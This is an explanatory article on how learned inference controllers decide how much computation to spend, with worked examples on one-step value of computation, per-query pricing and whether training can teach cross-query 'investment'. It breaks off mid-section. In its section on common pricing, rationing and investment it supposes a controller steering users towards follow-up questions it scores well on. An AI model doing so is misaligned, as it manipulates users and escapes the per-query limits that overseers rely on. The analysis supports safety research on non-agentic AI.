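# Does a learned inference controller optimise each query separately? One-step, per-query and per-episode limits on its objective

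## What an inference controller decides and where its objective ends

An inference controller is the part of an AI system that chooses which computations to run on a question and when to stop and answer. Inference here means using a model after it has been trained. Some controllers are fixed rules, such as "write eight solutions and return the most common answer". Others are learned, and can be small separate programs or part of the main model's behaviour. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude language models, the model itself decides on each request whether to reason before answering, and for how long.

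The problem is much older than language models. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the resulting decision (Good was thinking of chess programs). This work grew into the field of metareasoning, which studies how to go about making a decision. In its classical theory, the controller deliberates on one problem, stops and receives a score for its decision, and its objective ends there. A learned controller is trained on thousands of problems and then serves a long stream of them, so it is reasonable to ask whether its objective still ends with the current problem, or whether training can teach it to give up something on one problem for the sake of another.

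### The per-query objective

Given a competition mathematics problem, an inference controller can let the model answer at once, or have it write several independent solutions and return the answer that most of them reach. It can also search, extending promising partial solutions and dropping the rest, or check a finished solution for errors. After each step, the controller chooses again whether to compute more or stop. More computation costs money, because providers bill for the tokens (words or fragments of words) that a language model reads and writes. Delay can also be harmful. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that plans its next move while a sandstorm approaches. A longer calculation usually yields a better plan, but it drains the rover's power and leaves it exposed to the storm.

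Hay and colleagues turn this into a formal decision problem. The state is the list of results that the controller has obtained so far. Its possible actions are the computations still available, plus one more, which is to stop. Every computation earns a reward of −c, where c is its cost, and stopping earns the expected utility of whichever option now looks best. The value of a way of choosing computations is then

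E[ max μᵢ(S) − cN ]

where N is the number of computations before stopping, S is the set of results in hand at that point, μᵢ(S) is the expected utility of option i given those results, max picks the best option, and E is the average over how things might turn out. Nothing comes after the stop. *Learning to select computations* (2017) adds an assumption that usually goes without saying, namely that computations have no external effects. Under these definitions a computation can be good for only one thing, a better answer to the present problem.

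Work on language models often simplifies the choice to a single budget, fixed before the model starts. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose for each query the budget that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

Acc(x, b) − λ·C(b)

A query x is one question that somebody asks the system. The budget b is the amount of computation the system uses to answer it, for instance the number of solutions the model writes. Acc(x, b) is the expected quality of the answer to x at that budget, here the probability that it is correct. C(b) expresses the budget in units of computation, so C(b) = b if each solution counts as one unit. λ (lambda) is the expected accuracy that one more unit of computation must add to be worth using.

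Suppose that one solution to a question gives the right answer with probability 0.60, a vote among four with probability 0.75, and a vote among sixteen with probability 0.78. With a penalty λ of 0.02 per solution, the three budgets score 0.58, 0.67 and 0.46, so the controller should sample four solutions. For the same question, sixteen becomes the best choice by a small margin if λ falls to 0.002, and a single solution is best if λ rises to 0.06. When λ is zero, the formula favours a smaller budget only if extra computation makes the answer worse.

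### Where the objective can end

The formula above stops at the query, but two other stopping points also matter. The next computation comes earlier, and the end of an episode or session usually comes later. People unfortunately use "myopic" for all three, though they are different sorts of thing.

Considering only the next computation is an approximation. To calculate a computation's exact value, a controller would have to consider every computation that might follow it, which Lin and colleagues judge impractical. They instead assume that the system will do no more computation after the current step, much as Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each step of a search as though it were the last. This assumption changes how the controller estimates a computation's value, but not what the computation is supposed to achieve.

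In deployed systems, the limit at the query is largely a rule set by the operator, the company or developer that runs the model for its users. Claude's operators can put a hard cap on the tokens of each request, counting reasoning and answer together. They can also choose an effort level, which Anthropic's *Effort* describes as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI offers a similar pair of settings for its reasoning models. The operator also partly decides what counts as one query. A security audit of a code repository is a single question to the person who asks for it, but the model may need dozens of requests to finish it, with tool calls between them. A per-request cap applies to each one separately. The feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* instead gives the model one advisory token allowance for the whole series, with a running countdown that the model can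 see. If the software shortens the conversation history along the way, the operator can carry the remaining allowance forward.

Such a rule limits how many tokens the controller uses, but not what it uses them for. Even under a strict cap, the controller could still use some of its tokens on something that helps only later. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on how it was trained.

An episode is the unit of behaviour that a training process scores with one total reward, so the limit at the episode is a property of the training signal. In some methods the episode is exactly one query. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, train a model to reason at length only where it helps. Their reward, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) sets it out, is

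R = [ log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) ] − γ·l(z)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer, z the chain of reasoning and π the model's probability. The bracket measures how much more probable the model finds the correct answer with the reasoning than without it. The reward is this amount minus a penalty of γ for each of the l(z) tokens in the reasoning. Every term concerns the same question, so nothing on a later question can change this reward. By contrast, if developers score a coding agent once, at the end of a hundred-step task, the episode is a hundred steps long, and an early step that looks wasteful by itself can prove worthwhile by raising the final score.

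A session is a series of queries that share a user, a stored memory or a context window (the text a model can take in at one time). The session determines which information can pass from one query to the next, while the episode determines which results count together. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models bring their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation into the next one, which its earlier models did not. Developers could train on such a conversation as a single episode, or they could score each answer separately. With separate scores, information would still pass between queries, but an earlier answer would get no credit for improving a later one.

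These boundaries can fall in different places within one system. For example, a controller might value its computations one step at a time, work under a cap on each request, and have been trained on episodes of fifty requests.

### One network for many queries

Applying Zhai and colleagues' formula directly to a new question requires knowing Acc(x, b) at every budget, which means running the computations that the controller is meant to save. They therefore do this work in advance on a set of questions. They collect 48 responses to each question, use them to estimate the model's accuracy at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses, and work out the best budget for that question. They then train a small classifier to predict the best budget for a new question from features that take little compute to obtain, such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty after a single pass.

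This is amortisation, which means training one network on many queries so that it can quickly produce what the system would otherwise have to work out afresh for each one. The word comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large cost over many years.

Amortisation also changes what one can conclude from the objective. When a program evaluates a formula for every query, anyone can read the formula to see what the objective covers. A trained network contains no such formula, only weights produced by training on the objective its designers wrote. All queries share those weights, so when training adjusts them for one query, it also changes how the network handles others. A per-query formula in the design is therefore not enough to prove that a learned controller won't optimise for anything beyond the current query, though this doesn't show that it will.

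### Common pricing, rationing and investment

"Trading across queries" can describe three different practices, so a controller that generates one solution for a simple sum and sixteen for an olympiad problem may seem to be trading one query off against the other when it is not.

Common pricing applies the same penalty per unit of compute to every query and treats each query separately, so some get more compute than others. Using more compute on one query does not reduce the amount another can use. Zhai and colleagues start with an average budget shared by all queries, which links them, but once they have found the penalty that meets this budget, they can decide each query without considering the others.

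In rationing, the controller spends less on one query so that compute remains for another. A student with three hours for ten exam questions may leave the fourth half finished because the ninth carries more marks. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) poses the problem in this form: given n queries and a total budget B, choose the amounts c(x₁), …, c(xₙ) that give the best average score, subject to

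c(x₁) + … + c(xₙ) ≤ B

A unit that goes to one query is gone for all the others.

Investment means accepting a worse result or using more resources on this query in order to do better on later ones. A cook who serves dinner late to sharpen the knives makes tonight's meal worse but the rest of the week's cooking easier. An AI system might invest by storing a long note in memory that doesn't help with the present answer but helps with the next. More worryingly, it might give an answer that steers the user towards follow-up questions on which it scores well.

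With two queries under common pricing, the net value of each depends only on its own budget, b₁ or b₂, and the controller can choose each budget freely. Rationing keeps the two values separate but constrains the sum of the budgets. With investment, the second query's value also depends on h, which is whatever the handling of the first query left behind. If writing a note lowers the first query's net value by 0.06 and raises the second's by 0.10, a controller that maximises the total will write it and gain 0.04, while one that maximises only the first query's value will not.

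Of the three practices, only investment gives the controller a stake in what happens after its answer. Having a stake doesn't require desires; it means that the controller's score depends on what its answer, or anything else it leaves behind, goes on to cause. With common pricing, the best choice on a query would be the same if no other query ever arrived. Rationing requires some forecast of how many queries will come and how hard they will be, because they compete for the same stock of compute. But it treats those queries as given, so what the user does with the first answer makes no difference, and only the leftover compute carries over. Investment helps because the controller can change the situation in which it meets the next query.

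Rationing and investment are nevertheless less distinct than their definitions suggest. A reward summed over a whole session can encourage both. Investment also requires a way for the treatment of one query to alter another, so a system that already rations under such a reward may begin to invest once it has a memory.

### Systems that answer without pursuing goals

The difference matters a great deal to researchers who hope to build very capable AI that answers questions and has no aims of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads one such effort, called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a model of the world combined with a machine that uses the model to answer questions. It would help scientists and vet the actions of AI agents that people have less reason to trust.

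*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that contains something close to a learned inference controller. Its Predictor estimates how probable a statement is, either directly or by averaging over sets of intermediate statements that bear on the question. A learned component, the Explainer, proposes those statements, and so does part of a controller's work by amortisation. The Predictor itself is stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires a training signal that concerns only accuracy on the given query.

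The designers rely on this limit partly because the harms they most want to exclude would require many errors that fit together across many queries. Common pricing gives a system no reason to produce such errors, but investment could. Fornasiere and colleagues demand strict neutrality only of the component that assigns probabilities. They hold the component that generates the reasoning, and thereby chooses much of the computation, to a lower standard because the first component will check its work.

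## Deciding one computation at a time

The shortcut of valuing each computation as though it were the last often makes a controller stop too early. Later methods corrected much of this error, and a controller trained on whole queries can avoid it entirely by learning multi-step plans. Planning further ahead within a query does not mean that the controller is closer to planning beyond it.

### The value of a computation

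In the decision problem of Hay and colleagues, the state is a list of results. These results matter because of what they imply about the options, so *Learning to select computations* treats the state as a belief, a probability distribution over how good each option is. Its running example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Each weather simulation predicts whether one city will suffer serious damage, and the manager uses the result to update the estimate for that city. At any point the manager can stop simulating and give the orders that look best.

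Let s be the current belief and U(s) the expected utility of the option that looks best under it. A computation a costs c and leads to a new belief s′, which depends on the result. The value of continuing as well as possible from s is then

V(s) = max{ U(s), maxₐ E[V(s′)] − c }

The controller either stops and collects U(s), or pays c for the most promising computation and faces the same choice again from s′. The value of computation, VOC, is the amount by which running a beats stopping now:

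VOC(a, s) = E[V(s′)] − c − U(s)

An ideal controller always runs the computation with the highest VOC and stops when none is above zero.

No computation changes the controller's estimates on average. If the manager expected the next simulation to raise the estimated danger, the estimate should already be higher. A computation can still be valuable, because the controller picks its answer after it has the result. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which deals with language-model agents that can keep working on a task or escalate it, compares this with share prices. In the standard model, today's price is the best forecast of tomorrow's, but an option on the share is still worth money because its holder can use it if the price moves the right way and discard it otherwise.

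The formula is hard to evaluate because V(s′) depends on every computation that might follow. Hay and colleagues show that an exact calculation is feasible for a choice between one known and one unknown option, with effort that grows with the square of 1/c, but it is infeasible in most realistic problems.

### The one-step shortcut and how it fails

Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, describe the two simplifications that Russell and Wefald used to make the calculation manageable. Under the "meta-greedy" assumption, the controller judges each computation alone, never as part of a sequence. Under the "single-step" assumption, it supposes that the system will answer as soon as that computation ends. Together they replace V(s′) with U(s′):

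VOC₁(a, s) = E[U(s′)] − c − U(s)

This is easy to calculate, but it gives a computation no credit unless one of its possible results would, by itself, change the answer.

Suppose that a system must choose between two options, each of which either succeeds (worth 1) or fails (worth 0). The known option succeeds 70% of the time. The system has no information about the other option, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). Each test of the unknown option subtracts 0.005 from the payoff. After k successes in n tests, the option's expected success rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so it begins at 1/2. One success raises it to 0.667, and one failure lowers it to 0.333. Both are below 0.7, so the system would choose the known option whatever the result of a single test. VOC₁ is therefore −0.005, and the one-step rule stops without testing.

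A plan of up to two tests does better than stopping at once. The first test succeeds with probability 1/2, and if it does, the second succeeds with probability 2/3, so the chance of two successes is 1/3. Two successes would raise the unknown option's expected rate to 0.75, which beats the known option by 0.05, so the plan gains 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, on average. The controller runs the second test only if the first succeeds, so testing subtracts 0.005 + 0.0025 = 0.0075 on average, leaving a net gain of about 0.009. The one-step rule would also run the second test after a success, because that test's value would then be 0.028, but it never runs the first.

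Longer plans do even better, up to a certain length. The table shows the results when the controller keeps testing until a test fails or it reaches a set maximum.

| Maximum number of tests | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0050 | −0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0167 | 0.0075 | 0.0092 |
| 3 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 | 0.0158 |
| 4 | 0.0267 | 0.0104 | 0.0163 |

Successive tests add 0, 0.0167, 0.0083 and 0.0017. The one-step rule fails here because the returns rise before they fall. *Learning to select computations* points out that the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

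How often returns rise first is an empirical question. Tolpin and Shimony ran into this problem while tuning industrial imaging machines. Their one-step controller almost never measured a setting whose quality was very uncertain, even when a few measurements would probably have shown it to be the best. They reproduced the effect in a small example with very noisy measurements, where the benefit of each extra measurement increased until the third and then decreased. They note that marketing researchers have found similar S-shaped returns.

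Deciding one computation at a time can be harmless under time pressure. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) tested a tool-using agent in a simulated task that heavily penalised delay, and varied the weight on the value of one further step across four settings, including zero. The results were practically identical across 200 random seeds, because after each laboratory query no further query was worth the delay. The finding comes from a single urgent environment, and *Cognitive Friction* acknowledges that looking ahead may help when there is less time pressure.

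Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule can stop too soon but never too late, because whenever it runs a computation, the optimal controller would also compute. If the rule would stop in a given state and in every state that could follow, then stopping is optimal. In the example above, one more test after n tests can gain at most 0.21/(n + 3), where 0.21 is 0.70 × 0.30. Once n reaches 39, this is no more than the cost of a test, whatever the results so far, so the optimal controller stops by then.

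### Looking further without solving everything

A rule that looks two steps ahead would handle this example, but it would fail if the known option were worth 0.76, because two successes raise the estimate to only 0.75, while longer plans are still worthwhile. No fixed number of steps is enough in general. Hay and colleagues give a case in which the optimal controller may keep computing for any length of time, though longer runs are increasingly unlikely.

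Tolpin and Shimony's "semi-myopic" methods instead assign values to whole batches of computations, with some restriction on which batches count. Their preferred version is the blinkered estimate, which allows a batch of any size as long as every measurement in it concerns the same option. In the two-option problem, a fixed batch of two tests has a net value of 0.0067 and a batch of three has 0.010, so the controller starts testing. It runs only the first test of the best batch and then recalculates the values, so it can stop early if that test fails.

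They compared the two rules on simulated choices by regret, the shortfall from picking the best item without needing any computation to find it. With two items, the blinkered rule cut regret by up to 0.30, when the largest possible difference was 0.5. With four items, the improvement reached 0.44, although the blinkered rule did very slightly worse in two of the sixteen settings. Hay and colleagues later used a more exact version of the blinkered rule, which plans adaptively about one option instead of assuming a fixed batch. It clearly beat every other method they tried on a problem with 25 options. The one-step rule soon got stuck because no single computation could alter its choice.

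Blinkered estimates require each computation to be relevant to only one option, but in planning this is usually false. For example, a fact about one street affects every route that uses that street.

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues let the controller learn how far to depart from the one-step value. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), starts from two limits. The benefit of running a computation and then continuing well is at least the benefit of stopping right after it. It is at most the benefit of learning everything, known as the value of perfect information. For the first test in the two-option problem, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit 0.045, which is the average amount by which the unknown option's true rate exceeds 0.70, counting zero whenever it falls short. BMPS estimates the value of a computation as a mixture:

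w₁·VOI₁ + w₂·VPI + w₃·VPIₛᵤᵦ − w₄·cost

VOI₁ is the one-step benefit before costs, and VPI is the value of perfect information. VPIₛᵤᵦ is the value of perfect information about only the facts the computation concerns, such as the danger to one city. The first three weights add up to 1. The weight on cost can exceed 1, because starting a plan usually means running more than one computation. With w₁ and w₂ at one half and w₄ at 2, the first test scores 0.0225 − 0.010 = 0.0125, and the controller runs it.

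To find good weights, BMPS tries a set of them on many simulated problems, measures the average reward after costs, and uses the result to choose the next set. It needs few trials because it has few weights to learn. In a task where the controller gathered evidence before a yes-or-no prediction, BMPS beat the one-step rule by 20.3% on average and never fell more than 5.2% below the optimum. When the controller had to choose among two to five options, BMPS scored 0.654, against 0.660 for the optimal policy, 0.656 for the blinkered rule and 0.60 for the one-step rule. A standard deep reinforcement learning system scored 0.58 on the same task despite far more training. BMPS did best on tree-shaped planning problems, earning 0.392 units of reward per action against 0.368 for an adapted blinkered rule and 0.307 for the one-step rule.

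The exact solutions of the yes-or-no task also show when the one-step shortcut is good enough. With a penalty of 0.001 per computation, the true value of computation depended mostly on the value of perfect information. With a penalty of 0.1, it equalled the one-step value, as expected when a second computation is rarely worthwhile.

Callaway and colleagues' results come from small artificial problems. The controller needs an exact model of how its own computations behave, and the time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The method can still be useful when computations are slow. In a simulated version of the tornado problem, BMPS took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation, which then ran for between fifteen minutes and sixteen hours. It made better evacuation decisions than a strategy that spread the simulations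 evenly over the cities.

Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, apply a similar pair of limits to Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program simulates many possible continuations before it chooses a move. They imagine two rooms, one with two boxes of money and the other with five. A visitor picks a room and then opens one box. If the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a visitor who must choose the box blindly expects 0.5 in either room, while one who may look inside all the boxes first expects 0.67 in the room with two and 0.83 in the room with five.

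A move's static value is its value if the program computes nothing more before acting. Its dynamic value is its value if the program resolves every uncertainty by the time it needs to. With any realistic amount of further computation, the move's value lies between the two. In a small version of peg solitaire, a program that chose simulations by static value did best on small budgets. With larger budgets, the dynamic version matched the strongest rival method. Sezener and Dayan caution that these values take a lot of computation to calculate, so they help mainly when the simulations themselves are slow.

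### What training on whole queries changes

All these methods assign a value to each computation before running it, but a trained controller need not. Suppose a network faces the two-option problem many thousands of times and receives one score at the end of each attempt, the payoff minus the cost of its tests. Attempts that stop immediately average 0.700, and those that follow the two-test plan average 0.709. If training strengthens whatever behaviour scores higher, it will favour running the first test, even though that test can never change the choice by itself. This training doesn't assume that computation stops after one step, though the network may need a great many attempts to detect the difference in scores, because it is small and each payoff is either 0 or 1.

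In reinforcement learning on language models, an episode is usually one complete response, and the reward typically arrives at its end, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Developers nearly always set the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, to 1, so the first token of a response gets as much credit for a correct answer as the last. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* avoids the one-step error in the same way, by rewarding a chain of reasoning as a whole. A chain whose opening lines don't improve the answer on their own can still earn a good reward if later lines build on them.

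A learned controller can also keep the one-step assumption, depending on how it scores computations. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and can refine each prediction up to four times. A small learned component decides whether to refine again by predicting the gain from the next update alone and comparing it with a threshold. This works well if the gains shrink from one update to the next, but it could miss an update that helps only in combination with another.

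Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, trained a controller on the whole-query objective to decide when a language model should stop reasoning. They let the model reason in full on about 40,000 mathematics problems, then cut the reasoning off after each paragraph, made the model answer at once and checked the answer. From these checks they calculated the reward for stopping at each point, defined as accuracy minus λ for every token used. The controller gives a probability of stopping after each paragraph, and they trained it to maximise the average reward over all possible stopping points.

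With one of the models tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the controller shortened the reasoning by 59.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. On the harder problems of the AIME competition, it shortened the reasoning by only 6.9%. This is roughly the desired pattern, because long reasoning is more often useful on hard problems.

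Ehab and colleagues also prove that confidence in the current answer is a poor guide to stopping. Two unfinished solutions might each have a 5% chance of being right if the model answers now. One more token would complete the first correctly, while the second would run for eight more tokens and end in a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and each extra token deducts 0.1, a controller that can distinguish the two continues the first, stops the second and averages 0.475. A rule based only on confidence must treat both alike, and averages 0.05 whether it stops or continues.

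Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) separate the forecast from the decision in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*. Their system, BELT, reads a model's internal activity to predict whether an immediate answer would be correct, whether the answer would be correct if the model continued to its natural end, whether a correct answer will appear at any later point, and whether the present answer matches the final one. A simple rule, fitted to the reward for the whole query, then uses these forecasts to decide whether to stop or continue. On five sets of mathematics problems unlike those used in training, BELT used 41% fewer tokens with one model and 51% fewer with another, without losing accuracy. Adding the forecast about later correct answers to those about the immediate and final answers directly tests the value of looking ahead, and it increased the saving by a modest 1.7 to 2.0 percentage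 points.

A suitable objective does not guarantee that training finds a good plan. When Ni and colleagues trained the same network directly on the whole-query reward, starting from random weights, it ended up either never stopping or always stopping. The training signal fades as the probability of stopping approaches 0 or 1, so the network cannot easily leave either extreme. Ehab and colleagues had a similar problem at low token prices and avoided it by starting with a higher price and lowering it in stages.

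Other controllers do more than decide when to stop. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to supervise the reasoning of a separate model, which stays unchanged. At paragraph breaks, the controller issues an instruction to continue, be more concise, skip unnecessary steps or conclude. A correct solution earns a reward, with a bonus if it is shorter than other correct solutions to the same problem, and all the instructions issued along the way share the credit. Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, the controller raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 4.7 points and cut its output length by 53.3%. Because the reward depends on the finished solution, an instruction can earn credit for an improvement that appears many paragraphs later.

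### Why a longer plan still ends at the answer

None of this extends the controller's objective to the next query. The exact value V(s′) accounts for more computations than the one-step value U(s′), but every path in the calculation still ends with an answer to the present query, and nothing after that answer counts towards the value. If the same unknown option were going to come up again in a later query, the present tests would be worth more, but a perfect controller for the present query would still run the same tests.

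The training signal also stops at the answer. In Yang and colleagues' account, a discount factor of 1 gives later rewards full weight, but the sum of rewards ends with the response. Wen and colleagues sample a group of attempts at each problem and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. So if something the controller did on one problem helped with another, the benefit would show up only in the other problem's rewards, and the earlier action would get no credit for it.

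*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) also limits its objective to one computation at a time, although it concerns agents that take many actions. Its controller learns from recorded stretches of reasoning, each leading to one action. For each stretch, the training objective adds up the results of stopping at every possible point, weighted by the probability of stopping there and discounted for the delay. The controller can therefore learn to wait through several unhelpful passages for a useful one, but the objective does not include later actions.

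People can use controllers with this narrow training in longer tasks without retraining them. Ni and colleagues trained controllers on separate mathematics questions, then used them unchanged in text-based games where an agent thinks before each move. In ScienceWorld, the controllers cut 85% of the thinking without lowering the score. In ALFWorld, where thinking mattered much more, the best version cut about 20% with no loss of success, though the margin of error was wide. Training had never rewarded the controllers for how thinking on one move might affect the rest of the game.

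An objective needs a separate change to credit computation for its benefit to later decisions. In the board game Go, simulations run for one move can also inform the next, and Hay and colleagues judged that including this benefit would require a nontrivial extension of their theory. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration computation across questions. We would expect this if training scores each question alone, although models could also fail because rationing is difficult.

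## Training one controller on many queries at a fixed price

In the simplest case, a controller handles separate queries with one set of weights and keeps no memory between them. An average compute budget still links the queries. Zhai and colleagues convert this budget into a price on compute, and their derivation shows why doing so removes the link.

### From an average budget to a price

Let π(x) be the budget that the controller chooses for query x, and let B be the most that the operator will spend per query on average. The controller should make the average accuracy, E[Acc(x, π(x))], as large as possible, subject to

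E[C(π(x))] ≤ B

where E now averages over the queries that arrive. Because the limit applies to the average, nobody can tell from one query alone whether its budget is affordable.

A standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation replaces the limit with a charge of λ for every unit of compute. For N queries, the quantity to maximise becomes

(1/N) Σᵢ [ Acc(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) − λ·C(π(xᵢ)) ] + λB

The final term does not depend on the controller. The rest is a sum of brackets, one per query, each containing only that query's accuracy and cost. Once λ is set, the controller can maximise the total by maximising each bracket separately.

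Suppose that an operator has six units of compute for three queries, whose chances of a correct answer depend on the budget as follows.

| Query | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Giving each query two units yields 1.72 expected correct answers. Giving A one unit, B four and C one also uses six units but yields 1.85. The controller can find this split without comparing the queries. At λ = 0.05, budgets of one, two and four units have net values of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.77 for A, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 for B, and 0.05, 0.01 and −0.08 for C. Choosing the highest net value for each query gives A one unit, B four and C one. Any price between 0.01 and 0.075 gives the same result. Below 0.01, a second unit becomes worthwhile for A and C, and above 0.075, the price of B's last two units exceeds the 0.15 they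 add. B's calculation doesn't depend on A or C, so B would get four units even if it were the only query.

C is the hardest query, but it gets no more compute than A because extra compute hardly helps. Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern in MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. Voting among sixteen responses instead of using one raised accuracy by 7.2 to 8.5 percentage points on medium-difficulty problems, but by only 2.7 to 4.3 points on the hardest ones they used. Even with an average budget of three responses, the best allocation gave 63% to 69% of problems a single response.

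*CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to search networks of linked facts, interprets λ in the usual economic way, as the accuracy that one more unit of average budget would add at the best allocation. The same method can handle several resources at once, and *CLAUSE* uses a separate λ for tokens, interaction steps and the size of the network that the agents explore.

The price λ still has to be chosen to fit the budget. Zhai and colleagues prove that the average cost never rises as λ rises. Suppose that, for one query, the larger of two budgets uses d more units and adds g to the accuracy. Its advantage over the smaller one is g − λd, which shrinks as λ grows and changes sign only once, at λ = g/d. A higher price can therefore move a query from a larger budget to a smaller one, but never back. Since no query's cost rises with λ, the average cannot rise either. A program can therefore search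 for the right price by trying one, checking whether the average cost is too high or too low, and halving the remaining range each time. With the language model DeepSeek-V3 on MATH, the search settled within about ten steps, at prices of 0.057, 0.021 and 0.008 for average budgets of 1.5, 2 and 3 responses.

Some budgets cannot be met exactly at any price. In the three-query example, lowering λ raises the total from 3 units to 4, 6, 8 and 12, but never gives 5. Under a strict limit of five units, the controller does best by giving two units to B, two to either A or C, and one to the other. This yields 1.71 expected correct answers, but A's allocation now depends on C's. If the limit applies only on average, the controller can choose with equal probability whether B gets two units or four. That yields 1.775, and the queries are independent again. Zhai and colleagues state that the priced problem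 and the original one always have the same optimum. The example shows that this requires random choices, which they use in their experiments. With thousands of queries the difference hardly matters, because it involves only a few leftover units, although a strict pool that runs down as queries arrive is harder to handle.

### Learning the choices

In the procedure Zhai and colleagues call solve-then-learn, they first work out the best budgets, then train their classifier with those budgets as labels. The price affects the classifier only through these labels. If harder queries arrive after deployment, average spending may drift away from B, and the classifier will not adjust.

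They also prove that the classifier's mistakes reduce average net value by at most the probability of a mistake times the largest loss a mistake can cause on any one query. In the three-query example at λ = 0.05, the worst mistake is to give B one unit, which loses 0.15. A classifier that errs on 10% of such queries therefore loses at most 0.015 per query on average. Confusing neighbouring budgets usually causes a smaller loss. For example, B loses 0.05 if it gets two units instead of four.

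The experiments used DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on 200 MATH problems, and DeepSeek-V3 alone on 200 of the easier GSM8K problems. The largest improvement came from Qwen2.5-7B with an average budget of three responses, where accuracy rose from 0.491 with a uniform budget to 0.554 with the learned controller, a relative gain of 12.8%. This comparison favours the controller because three was not one of the available budgets. The uniform method therefore used two responses per question while the controller averaged 2.58, and a vote between two responses is no better than a single response. Random budgets averaging 2.98 responses scored 0.515. The controller's relative gain over them was 7.6%, with less compute. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.946 to 0.965.

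The classifier chose the best budget for between 91% and 99% of questions, and its accuracy was at most 1.4 percentage points below that of the ideal allocation. The high match rate is less impressive because a budget of one response is best for most questions. In a separate test on data pooled from all three models, the classifier chose the best budget for only 82% of questions, and its accuracy was 1.9 points below the ideal.

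### Why an action earns no credit on another query

A classifier trained on labels cannot learn investment, because each label depends on one question. Whether a controller trained by reinforcement learning can do so is less clear, because the training sums rewards from many queries to adjust one set of weights.

Suppose that training draws n separate queries. On query xᵢ, the controller takes an action aᵢ, which may be a single budget or a whole sequence of computations, and earns a reward Rᵢ equal to the quality of the answer minus λ times the compute. Training aims to raise the expected total, E[R₁ + … + Rₙ]. By the policy-gradient theorem, which Yang and colleagues present as the basis of the usual methods for language models, the weights should move in the direction

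Σᵢ Σⱼ E[ Rⱼ · ∇ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ) ]

π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the controller takes action aᵢ on query xᵢ, and ∇ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the change in the weights that would make this action more likely. The term links an action to the reward on its own query when i = j, and to the reward on another query when i ≠ j. A controller could learn to invest from this second kind of credit.

With separate queries and no memory, all the terms that link different queries are zero. The action on xᵢ has no effect on Rⱼ, so the expectation splits into a product:

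E[Rⱼ] · E[ ∇ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] = E[Rⱼ] · 0

The second factor is zero because the action probabilities must add up to one. Any change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely, and these effects cancel on average. Only the terms that pair each action with its own reward remain.

If a controller without a memory writes a long note for the next query, that query cannot benefit from it, so the note's only effect is to lower the reward by the price of writing it. Training will therefore make such notes rarer, and would do the same to any other work done on one query to help another.

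Because the queries share weights, an update that improves the controller's behaviour on B may worsen it on A. This effect comes from training, and the reward for the action on B doesn't include it. If A's results suffer, A's own rewards push the weights back the next time a similar query comes up. Training therefore seeks the weights that maximise the average of the separate per-query values. This amounts to applying the same price to every query when the network can give each one its best budget.

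This argument covers only what the training signal rewards. It does not establish how the network would behave after deployment if its answers then affected later queries, but amortisation alone does not push it towards investment.

### Prices that move during training

Zhai and colleagues fix the price before they train the classifier. Developers who train a language model to control its own reasoning often adjust the price during training, which links the queries in a way the argument above did not include.

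Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set an average token budget B for the whole training set, so that hard questions can have longer responses than easy ones. Their reward for a response of length L is

r − λ·max{ (L − B)/B, 0 }

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each training step they compare the average length of the latest batch of responses with B. If the average is too high they raise λ, and if it is too low they reduce it. They also cap λ so that a long correct answer always scores more than a short wrong one.

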